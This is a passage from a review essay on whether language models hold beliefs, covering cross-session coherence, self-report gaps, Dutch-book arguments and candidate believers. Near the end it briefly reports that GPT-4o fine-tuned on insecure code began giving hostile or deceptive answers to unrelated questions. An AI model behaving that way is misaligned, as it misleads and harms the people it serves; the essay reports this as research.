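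In other tests, models have followed instructed costs less closely. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) used choices in medical cases to estimate how much worse a model treats a missed diagnosis than a false alarm, then told the model to adopt particular costs. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout usually moved in the right direction, but often by too little or too much. GPT-5 moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. The models also described their own priorities poorly. The costs that GPT-5 reported with minimal reasoning matched only 24% of its decisions, whereas costs estimated from its choices matched 82%. These models are older than GPT-5.6, and they could also defer the diagnosis, a third option that makes the costs harder to apply.

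Reasoning may explain part of Terra's success. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models tables of past cases, from which they could work out a probability, and asked for a decision at nine thresholds. A consistent model should switch from acting to not acting only once as the threshold rises. GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning always did so. Without reasoning, it did so in 82% to 90% of cases, depending on the complexity of the table. Qwen 3.6 without reasoning did so in 71% of cases on the simplest tables and 45% on the most complex. Even when the researchers supplied the probability, GPT-5.5 without reasoning chose the matching action only 87% to 90% of the time, so some of its errors came from applying the costs rather than from its beliefs.

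### One case, several lines of reasoning

So far, each combination of model and case has had one z. But the model reasons anew in each session, and it might reach different conclusions in two sessions that start from the same patient profile. Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, asks whether the belief would belong to the model, to the model with a particular system prompt, or to the model together with an entire conversation.

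Smolin and Wilder investigated this with a branching experiment on Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases per domain, they had the model reason about the event five times without asking for a number. They then continued each piece of reasoning five times, now asking for a probability. This gave 25 stated probabilities per case, in five groups of five, with the same initial reasoning within each group.

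The shared reasoning typically accounted for about half of the variance in the probabilities stated for one case. For example, if the averages of the five groups have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the answers within each group also have a standard deviation of 10 points, each source contributes half of the variance. The patient's details are the same throughout, so the differences between groups come from the reasoning the model happened to produce.

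The model's decisions changed too. In a second version, the researchers sampled 20 pieces of reasoning per case and asked all sixteen questions after each one. Answers predicted each other better when they followed the same reasoning than when they followed different reasoning about the same case, sometimes much better. Answers that followed different reasoning still predicted each other better than chance, so sessions with one model tend to share beliefs.

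This makes every coherence test that uses separate sessions harder to interpret. Two incompatible answers may come from two lines of reasoning, each coherent within its own session. The answer to Wilder's question determines whether the two responses come from one incoherent believer or two coherent ones.

### Self-reports within and across conversations

The effect of shared text is even stronger when models report on their own behaviour. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, gave eleven models questionnaires about what they intended to do in a specific task and then observed them doing it. In one set-up the task followed in the same conversation, and in the other it came in a separate one. The prompts never told the models to be consistent. The table gives average correlations:

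| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in one set-up and in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Giving in to social pressure | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Within a conversation, the link between the models' questionnaire answers and their behaviour averaged 0.40 over the first three tasks, about as high as for people. In separate conversations, the link disappeared for social pressure. The last column suggests why. The models' questionnaire answers stayed fairly similar whether or not the task followed, but their behaviour changed depending on whether the questionnaire came first, so the questionnaire must have influenced what they did next. For implicit bias, the link was stable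 but in the wrong direction, since a stronger stated intention to avoid bias went with more stereotyped responses.

Only two of the eleven models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation between self-reports and behaviour across conversations. Giving the models detailed characters to play made their self-reports more stable but did not restore the correlation in any model that had lost it. General personality questionnaires did not predict behaviour even within a conversation. Questions written specially for language models may not help much either. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that self-reports tracked behaviour only for verbosity.

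These results differ from those of Smolin and Wilder, whose strongest models gave matching answers to separate prompts, but the two studies tested different things. Kocielnik and colleagues asked about the models' own tendencies and compared runs that differed in settings such as temperature, the random seed and the wording of the system prompt. Those settings give little reason to expect different behavior, so a self-report from another conversation has little variation to predict. Smolin and Wilder compared 500 patients, some old and diabetic and others young and healthy. Any model that uses the profiles will give higher answers for the old, diabetic patients in every conversation.

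### Strength of evidence or belief

That difference also leads to the main objection to Smolin and Wilder's interpretation. All sixteen prompts about a patient contain the same profile. A simple formula could add points for age, diabetes and high blood pressure, and sixteen short rules could turn the total into a probability, a screening decision or a bet. That hidden total would predict all sixteen answers, but few people would say the formula believes anything. So z might only summarise how strong the evidence in the prompt is.

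Language models' choices often fit such formulas. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026), models chose between options, such as two drugs, rated low, medium or high on four attributes. A weighted sum of the differences in ratings predicted 80% of the choices. But when a model named the attribute that had mattered most, its answer matched the formula only 61% of the time. A number that predicts a model's choices may therefore be a poor guide to the reasons the model gives.

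The branching experiment answers the simplest version of the objection. The patient's profile was fixed, but stated probabilities and decisions still changed together, depending on the reasoning. A score calculated from the profile alone would not have changed. A defender of the objection can reply that the reasoning is part of the prompt by the time the model answers, so z summarises both the profile and the reasoning. This reply weakens the objection considerably, because a number that reflects how the model assessed the evidence in this session is much closer to a belief than a property of the patient is.

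Comparing models would help to show whether z describes the case or the model. Someone could infer z from one model's answers and use it to predict another model's decisions. If these predictions were as accurate as those based on the second model's own answers, z would describe the case. If they were less accurate, and especially if each model's decisions followed its own mistakes, z would describe something about the model. Werewolf is well suited to this test because a clever lie might fool one model and not another.

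Another test is to change the belief and see whether the decisions change with it. Sun and colleagues came close to this by training a small model, Qwen3-8B, to state accurate probabilities of severe hail. They measured losses as a share of the largest possible loss. Decisions based on the stated probabilities would have improved by 12.5 percentage points, but the model's actual decisions, made in separate sessions, improved by only 2.4. When they rewarded good decisions instead, the decisions improved by 18.4 points and those implied by the stated probabilities by only 2.0. If one number produced both kinds of answer, training on either should have improved the other by a similar amount. The gap was smaller in another task, based on tables of past cases, where most of the improvement in stated probabilities carried over to decisions. It also nearly vanished when the model stated its probability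 first and decided in the same conversation. Results from a model this small are weak evidence about the most capable ones, but the experiment shows how far the two kinds of answer depend on each other, which correlations between answers can miss.

The abstention experiments raise a different doubt about whether a single number is enough to describe a model's confidence. Kumaran and colleagues argue that the strength of evidence in a model's output distribution does not fully explain when the model abstains, and that its internal confidence has several dimensions.

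### A second dimension, freer curves and leftover information

Smolin and Wilder tested for a second dimension by giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one. If a model were, for example, unusually cautious about some patients however likely the disease was, the second number should have improved the predictions. It made almost no difference in any of the 27 combinations of model and domain. Replacing the logistic curves with flexible ones that only had to keep rising made no detectable difference either. These checks concern variation between cases, so they would not detect caution that applies equally to every patient, which would already be part of each question's threshold.

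They also checked whether the decisions contained information about who had the disease that z did not. If they contained none, then among patients with the same z, those the model chose to screen should be no more likely to have the disease than the others. The measure multiplies the difference in disease rates between the two groups by the share of patients screened and the share not screened, then divides by the overall disease rate. For the highly capable models, the average was below 5%. In the kidney data, where 18.2% of the test patients had the disease, a value of 5% with half the patients screened would mean a difference in disease rates of about 3.6 percentage points.

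This test is easier to pass than the one in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, which compared decisions with a single stated probability. Here the researchers inferred z from all sixteen answers, including the decision they were testing. The measure is also bound to be small for a model that follows a strict threshold, because almost all patients with the same z get the same decision. Low values therefore mean that the decisions add little information beyond z, but they are not independent of the finding that strong models' choices are predictable.

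### Questions the design leaves open

All sixteen questions about a case concern the same event, so the study tests whether a model's answers about that event agree, not whether its beliefs about different events obey the probability axioms. The researchers' sample Werewolf game would allow such a test. The game has two werewolves, and the model sees it from the view of a player who knows that both they and the first victim are innocent. The model's hidden degrees of belief that each of the six other living players is a werewolf should therefore sum to 2. A model could have a stable, highly predictive z for each of the six and still reach a total of 3.

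The fit doesn't measure accuracy either, since answers that were all wrong in the same way would fit just as well.

Smolin and Wilder studied only single decisions about one yes-or-no unknown, and they name longer tasks as future work. An agent that investigates a fault over many steps has to carry its belief forward and revise it, which none of the sixteen prompts requires. Smolin and Wilder also leave open whether a belief must correspond to a particular state inside the network. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) looks for such states and reports that changing internal activity along directions associated with truth reliably changes behaviour, though these internal signals were only moderately coherent.

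The paper acknowledges that predictability doesn't settle the philosophical question, since a sceptic could accept all of the results and still deny that language models believe anything. Wilder similarly argues that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs, so predictions support attributing beliefs to it only if they work by treating it as a roughly rational agent. This condition comes from the philosophical view called interpretationism.

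## Whether these patterns amount to belief

When someone looks out of the window and picks up an umbrella, we conclude that they expect rain, assuming that they want to stay dry and act sensibly on what they believe. Interpretationists think there is nothing more to having beliefs than being predictable in this way. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, describe the view as holding that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They point out that very simple creatures could qualify, and that the view requires neither consciousness nor intelligence.

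For language models, the argument runs:

1. A system has beliefs if attributing beliefs to it, on the assumption that it is roughly rational, predicts its behaviour well.
2. Attributing beliefs to some language models predicts their behaviour well.
3. Those models therefore have beliefs.

The first premise needs a limit, because anyone could "predict" a model's answers by inventing a separate belief for each one. According to Beckmann and Butlin's *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Lederman, who defend interpretationism about language models, look for sets of beliefs and desires that are coherent and relatively simple.

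The experiments give the second premise mixed support. Smolin and Wilder's single hidden number predicted most of the strongest models' decisions about a case, which is the kind of simple attribution the view requires. But in the betting experiment by Pal and colleagues, the GPT models bet against their own stated forecasts more often than not. An interpretationist can reply that the stated forecast wasn't the belief and look for another credence that fits both the forecast and the bet, but each such revision makes the interpretation less simple.

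Readers who think this makes belief too easy to attribute can use Chalmers's term "quasi-beliefs", from *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He says that models have whatever quasi-beliefs their behaviour supports, and the term leaves open whether these are beliefs in the full sense.

### A Dutch book from next-word prediction

Goldstein argues against the second premise in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*. He claims that a system that chooses its answers by their probability as text must contradict itself, even if its token probabilities are perfectly coherent.

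Suppose that A and B cannot both happen, and a model is unsure which of three hypotheses about their chances is right. Each hypothesis is coherent:

| | Token probability | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Hypothesis 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Most probable answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
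| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

In separate sessions, a model that always gives the most probable answer outputs 30% for A and 40% for B, the probabilities under the first hypothesis. For "A or B" it outputs 30%, because that is the probability under both of the other hypotheses, which have a combined probability of 0.6. If it uses these answers to price tickets that pay $100, it buys a ticket on A for $30 and one on B for $40, sells one on "A or B" for $30, and loses $40 whatever happens. A person with the same uncertainty would average the probabilities across the hypotheses, and those averages are coherent. Choosing answers at random makes the model's problem worse, because different answers can then come from different hypotheses.

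Choices can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a model gives the ranking A > B > C a probability of 0.4, and the rankings B > C > A, C > A > B and C > B > A a probability of 0.2 each. It will then choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each with a probability of 0.6. Someone could take it through this cycle of swaps indefinitely and charge a small fee for each one, which is called a money pump.

Many theories of belief require a basic level of coherence, and Goldstein thinks language models may fall below it. He accepts that how far below is an empirical question. His example allows an arbitrage profit of 0.133 per unit staked, which is about sixty times GPT-OSS-120B's average in Andrews and Sarkar's stock forecasts, although Mistral Small 3.2 did even worse than the example. A proof that some incoherence is unavoidable does little to show that models lack beliefs if the incoherence can be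 as small as GPT-OSS-120B's.

Goldstein considers three ways out for the model.

Within one continuous session, a capable model that can see it has already given 30% for A and 40% for B, two mutually exclusive events, will give 70% for "A or B". Andrews and Sarkar found that nearly all the incoherence disappeared when they asked about all the events together. Goldstein replies that this supports attributing coherent beliefs only to an agent that lasts as long as the session. He compares such an agent to a person who bets coherently only while they remember their earlier bets. That person may have formed coherent beliefs when they made the first bet, or may have incoherent beliefs and be following the earlier bets instead.

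**Coherent beliefs inside the network.** Goldstein imagines a person trapped inside a language model who can control only its token probabilities. Friends could not work out the person's beliefs from the bets the model accepts, but the person would still have them. He answers that an internal state is a belief only if it combines with desires to cause action, whereas a language model produces an answer because the answer is probable. But this describes only the last step. The network may already have weighed the costs, either internally or in the reasoning it writes out first. Goldstein grants this possibility but maintains that the outputs would still be incoherent. In Smolin and Wilder's experiment, the best models' choices closely followed the costs in the prompt, as one would expect if the models weigh costs before answering.

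**Different token probabilities.** A model could avoid the problem by being certain which number to write, for example 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B". Goldstein thinks training works against this, because it rewards models for spreading probability over many continuations. This is true of the first stage of training, but later training of chat models often pushes token probabilities towards 0 and 1. A model could also adjust its answer on "A or B" to fit its answers on A and B, even if its probabilities for the separate statements don't support that answer. Goldstein expects this adjustment to make the model worse at predicting text.

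### Incoherent people

People contradict themselves too. In Costello and Watts's experiments, participants committed the conjunction fallacy in almost half of their judgements about Irish weather, yet nobody concludes that they had no beliefs about the weather. If people can have beliefs despite this much incoherence, machines that are no more incoherent should be able to have them too.

Goldstein answers that people's errors and language models' errors have different explanations. An organism that did what it judged best 95% of the time and acted at random otherwise would still be best described as pursuing its goals. We can describe people as pursuing their goals with some noise, or with certain known biases. But he thinks a language model's behaviour is better explained by saying that it writes what its token probabilities favour.

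But a lower-level explanation doesn't necessarily replace a higher-level one. With a complete account of someone's neurons, we could also predict what they do, and they would still have beliefs. And we can't work out a model's token probabilities just from knowing that it follows them, but we might if we know that it treats a patient as having a 15% risk of kidney disease. Some of the models' errors also look like the specific biases Goldstein allows in people. For instance, weaker models tended to require more confidence to accept a bet than to make an equivalent medical decision.

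Memory is a more important difference. A person who notices a contradiction can correct it and remember the correction later. When a model corrects itself, the correction is lost at the end of the session unless developers retrain the model or a program includes the text in later sessions. People can therefore make their beliefs more coherent over time in a way that a model with fixed weights cannot.

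### Four standards for a belief inside the network

A model's behaviour may be the wrong evidence for deciding whether it has beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a model can't receive the money it wins in a bet and may not care about money. Researchers can, however, inspect and alter everything inside the network, so Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal state that marks statements as true or false and helps determine what the model writes.

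Some sceptics say that language models cannot have beliefs because they only predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproductive success, and we track the truth in many areas as a by-product. They propose four standards for belief, and a state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

Under the accuracy standard, most of the beliefs a probe reads from the network should be true on questions the model should be able to answer, because true beliefs are supposed to explain the model's success. A probe can meet this standard by detecting something that merely coincides with truth in the test sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein retested probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added sentences with "not", accuracy on common facts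 fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had been trained on other negated sentences.

To count as a belief, an internal state should be coherent, meaning that it roughly obeys the probability axioms, covers compound statements and stays the same when a sentence is reworded. Coherence is not enough on its own, because other properties are just as coherent as truth. For example, a statement and its negation also have opposite truth values within the world of a novel, so a probe that tracks what is true in the novel would pass this test.

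**Uniformity** means that the same method of reading beliefs should work for cities, numbers and job applicants. Marks and Tegmark found that the pattern separating true from false statements could differ even between affirmative and negative sentences about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this as weak evidence against a single representation of truth, since a better method might find a common pattern. Yax and colleagues' small models also give some reason to doubt uniformity, because their trained confidence was a good guide to accuracy only on familiar material.

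To count as a belief, a state must be one that the model uses when it produces an answer. Researchers can test this by changing the state and checking whether the answer changes as it should. It is hard to say how the answer should change, because an honest speaker and a liar both use their beliefs but say different things. Kumaran and colleagues controlled Gemma's abstentions with a pattern that the model clearly uses, but it is less clear that this pattern is a belief.

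Herrmann and Levinstein think it would not be very useful to say that models have beliefs if no internal state meets these standards. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) consider methods that look for beliefs in internal states too fragile and want to ground them in behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein examine internal representations and dispositions to act in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* The negation result supports Friedman and Duede's worry, although the standard of use already ties an internal state to what the model does.

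### Belief as a state that should be true

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, set a different condition. If you imagine that you are the head chef of a French restaurant, nothing is wrong with your imagining just because it is false. If you believe it, something is. They argue:

1. A state is a belief only if it is defective when false.
2. The internal states of a base model only have to help predict text, so a false state that does this well is not defective.
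3. Training that rewards truthful answers gives internal states the additional function of being true.
4. Base models therefore generally lack beliefs, but models trained for truthfulness can have them.

Herrmann and Levinstein would dispute the second premise's importance, since they think a state that tracks truth as a means to good prediction may be enough for belief. The dispute affects how we read Imran and colleagues' finding that larger base models updated in a more Bayesian way. On Hofweber and colleagues' view, those models had become better at predicting text without becoming more rational. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that the third premise has a weakness, because human raters can reward only what they think is true.

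If a model aims at truth, it ought to be coherent, because for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate whatever happens. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish failing to meet this requirement, as a person with contradictory beliefs does, from not being subject to it, like a toaster, which is neither rational nor irrational. By this reasoning, an incoherent chat model may have beliefs but reason badly.

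It is hard to tell whether incoherence in a model is a failure. A model trained on contradictory text may contradict itself because it learned the text well. In related experiments, the same group controlled the coherence of the training text and found that a model's probabilities seemed to track how incoherent the text was. Hofweber and colleagues also think that Bayesian updating does not yet apply to language models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for them. This seems too strict, because models that reasoned used experimental results almost exactly as Bayes' theorem requires when Filbry and colleagues put them in the prompt.

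### The Minimal Assent Connection

To apply the probability axioms, Hofweber and colleagues need a credence for each statement. Their Minimal Assent Connection takes it from the token probabilities that follow the question "Is it the case that p?":

credence in p = P(assent) / (P(assent) + P(dissent))

P(assent) is the total probability of "yes" and every other way of agreeing, including longer phrases, and P(dissent) is the total for "no" and its equivalents. Suppose assent has a probability of 0.54 and dissent 0.36, with the remaining 0.10 going to replies such as "As an AI language model, I can't comment". The credence is assent's share of the first two, 0.54/0.90 = 0.6. The credences in a statement and its negation come from two different questions, so they need not sum to 1, and a model can have credences that are incoherent.

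Hofweber and colleagues leave out phrases such as "I am quite sure that p". They regard such phrases as comments on the model's confidence, and these comments may not match its credence. If the ratio is 0.99 and the model writes "about 70%", its credence is 0.99 and its stated confidence is wrong.

The abstention experiments don't support giving token probabilities this authority, since verbal confidence helped predict the models' choices independently of those probabilities. Hofweber and colleagues also hold that models acquire beliefs mainly through training on human feedback, but this training tends to make token probabilities too extreme. Their definition leaves open whether the credence is the original ratio or one corrected by a higher temperature.

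It also assumes that the model isn't lying. For this reason, Hofweber and colleagues call what they measure "revealed belief". They doubt whether anyone can yet make sense of a language model's beliefs apart from the text it produces.

### Literal claims and doubtful measurements

Keeling and Street reject the same ratio in their 2024 paper, partly because it ignores answers such as "probably". They also object that "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" can produce different token probabilities, and that there is no reason to treat either wording as the right one.

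They ask more broadly what researchers mean when they say that a model is 75% confident. They think researchers usually mean it literally. Researchers offer measurements as evidence, and some say they want honest models, not just models that imitate a well-calibrated person. That aim makes sense only if the model has some real confidence to be honest about. Andrews and Sarkar are an exception because they make no claim about beliefs.

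Keeling and Street consider it plausible but unproven that language models have credences, or degrees of confidence. If a model finds its way through a simulated building using text commands and then describes the layout, credences about the building could explain this, but so could statistical patterns in language. Probes that detect truth don't prove that models have credences either, because a probe could predict truth from a model's desires if those happened to be stronger for true statements.

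They begin their sceptical argument by granting that models have credences. A measurement reveals a credence only if something links the two, and they find no reliable link for any of the usual methods. A stated percentage is one random draw from several that the model could have given. Repeated sampling reduces that problem, but the results depend on the user's settings. One common setting restricts the program to the most probable tokens, and a strict enough limit makes the answers almost identical whatever the model's credence.

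We can answer part of this argument without knowing the mechanism. People used thermometers before they understood heat, and one reason to trust them was that different thermometers agreed. Similarly, the strongest models gave answers to Smolin and Wilder's sixteen questions that agreed with each other. This agreement suggests that the answers have a common cause, though that cause may not be a credence.

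### Who holds the belief

All these arguments are about "the model", but several things could be the believer. The table follows the discussion in Beckmann and Butlin, who draw on Chalmers and others.

| Possible believer | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| The trained weights | The same in every session | They don't change during a conversation, and their behaviour varies greatly between contexts |
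| The hardware | A physical thing that does the computing | One conversation can move between servers, and one server handles many conversations |
| The model in one session | Later computations use the results of earlier ones | A service may switch models in the middle of a conversation |
| The conversation thread, whichever models continue it | Lasts through the whole conversation | A new model inherits the text but not the internal states |
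| A persona, such as the helpful assistant | Fairly stable beliefs and values, even across sessions | One model can play many characters, and it is hard to say where one ends |

Chalmers favours the thread, but Beckmann and Butlin think the model in one session is a better candidate, because a network stores intermediate results for each token and uses them when it processes later ones. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", a pattern for "rabbit" became active before Claude began the line. If another model took over after the first two words, it would receive those words but not the "rabbit" pattern, and might end the line with "habit".

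Jonathan Birch rejects both candidates. He argues that little more than the transcript connects one step of a conversation with the next, so the lasting partner we seem to talk to is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the stored results connect the steps much more richly. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 separate channels from earlier positions. Keeling and Street (2026) also oppose Birch and argue that the characters a model plays can have minds.

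Researchers accidentally found evidence for personas when they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model began to give hostile or deceptive answers to half of a set of unrelated questions, while a version trained on secure code never did. The narrow training seems to have shifted the model towards a different character. Beckmann and Butlin also cite work by Lampinen and colleagues, who found that the internal pattern separating true from false statements depends on the persona. If so, a probe may reveal what the current character treats as true, and the weights may not contain a single set of beliefs.

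Asking the model won't settle whether these patterns amount to belief. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), researchers trained models to use "I" to refer to their weights, a single instance or a whole family of models.

The coherence tests measure different things depending on what holds the beliefs. If the weights do, two incompatible answers from separate sessions are a contradiction by a single believer. If each session is a separate believer, the two disagree, and a Dutch book against them is no more a sign of irrationality than a bookmaker's profit from two customers who disagree about a race. If the assistant persona is the believer and appears in both sessions, it has contradicted itself, as with the weights.

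In Smolin and Wilder's branching experiment, the models' answers depended heavily on the reasoning in each session but also agreed to some extent across sessions, so the result fits neither extreme. We can't tell from the experiment whether that agreement comes from the weights, the persona or just the shared facts in the prompt.
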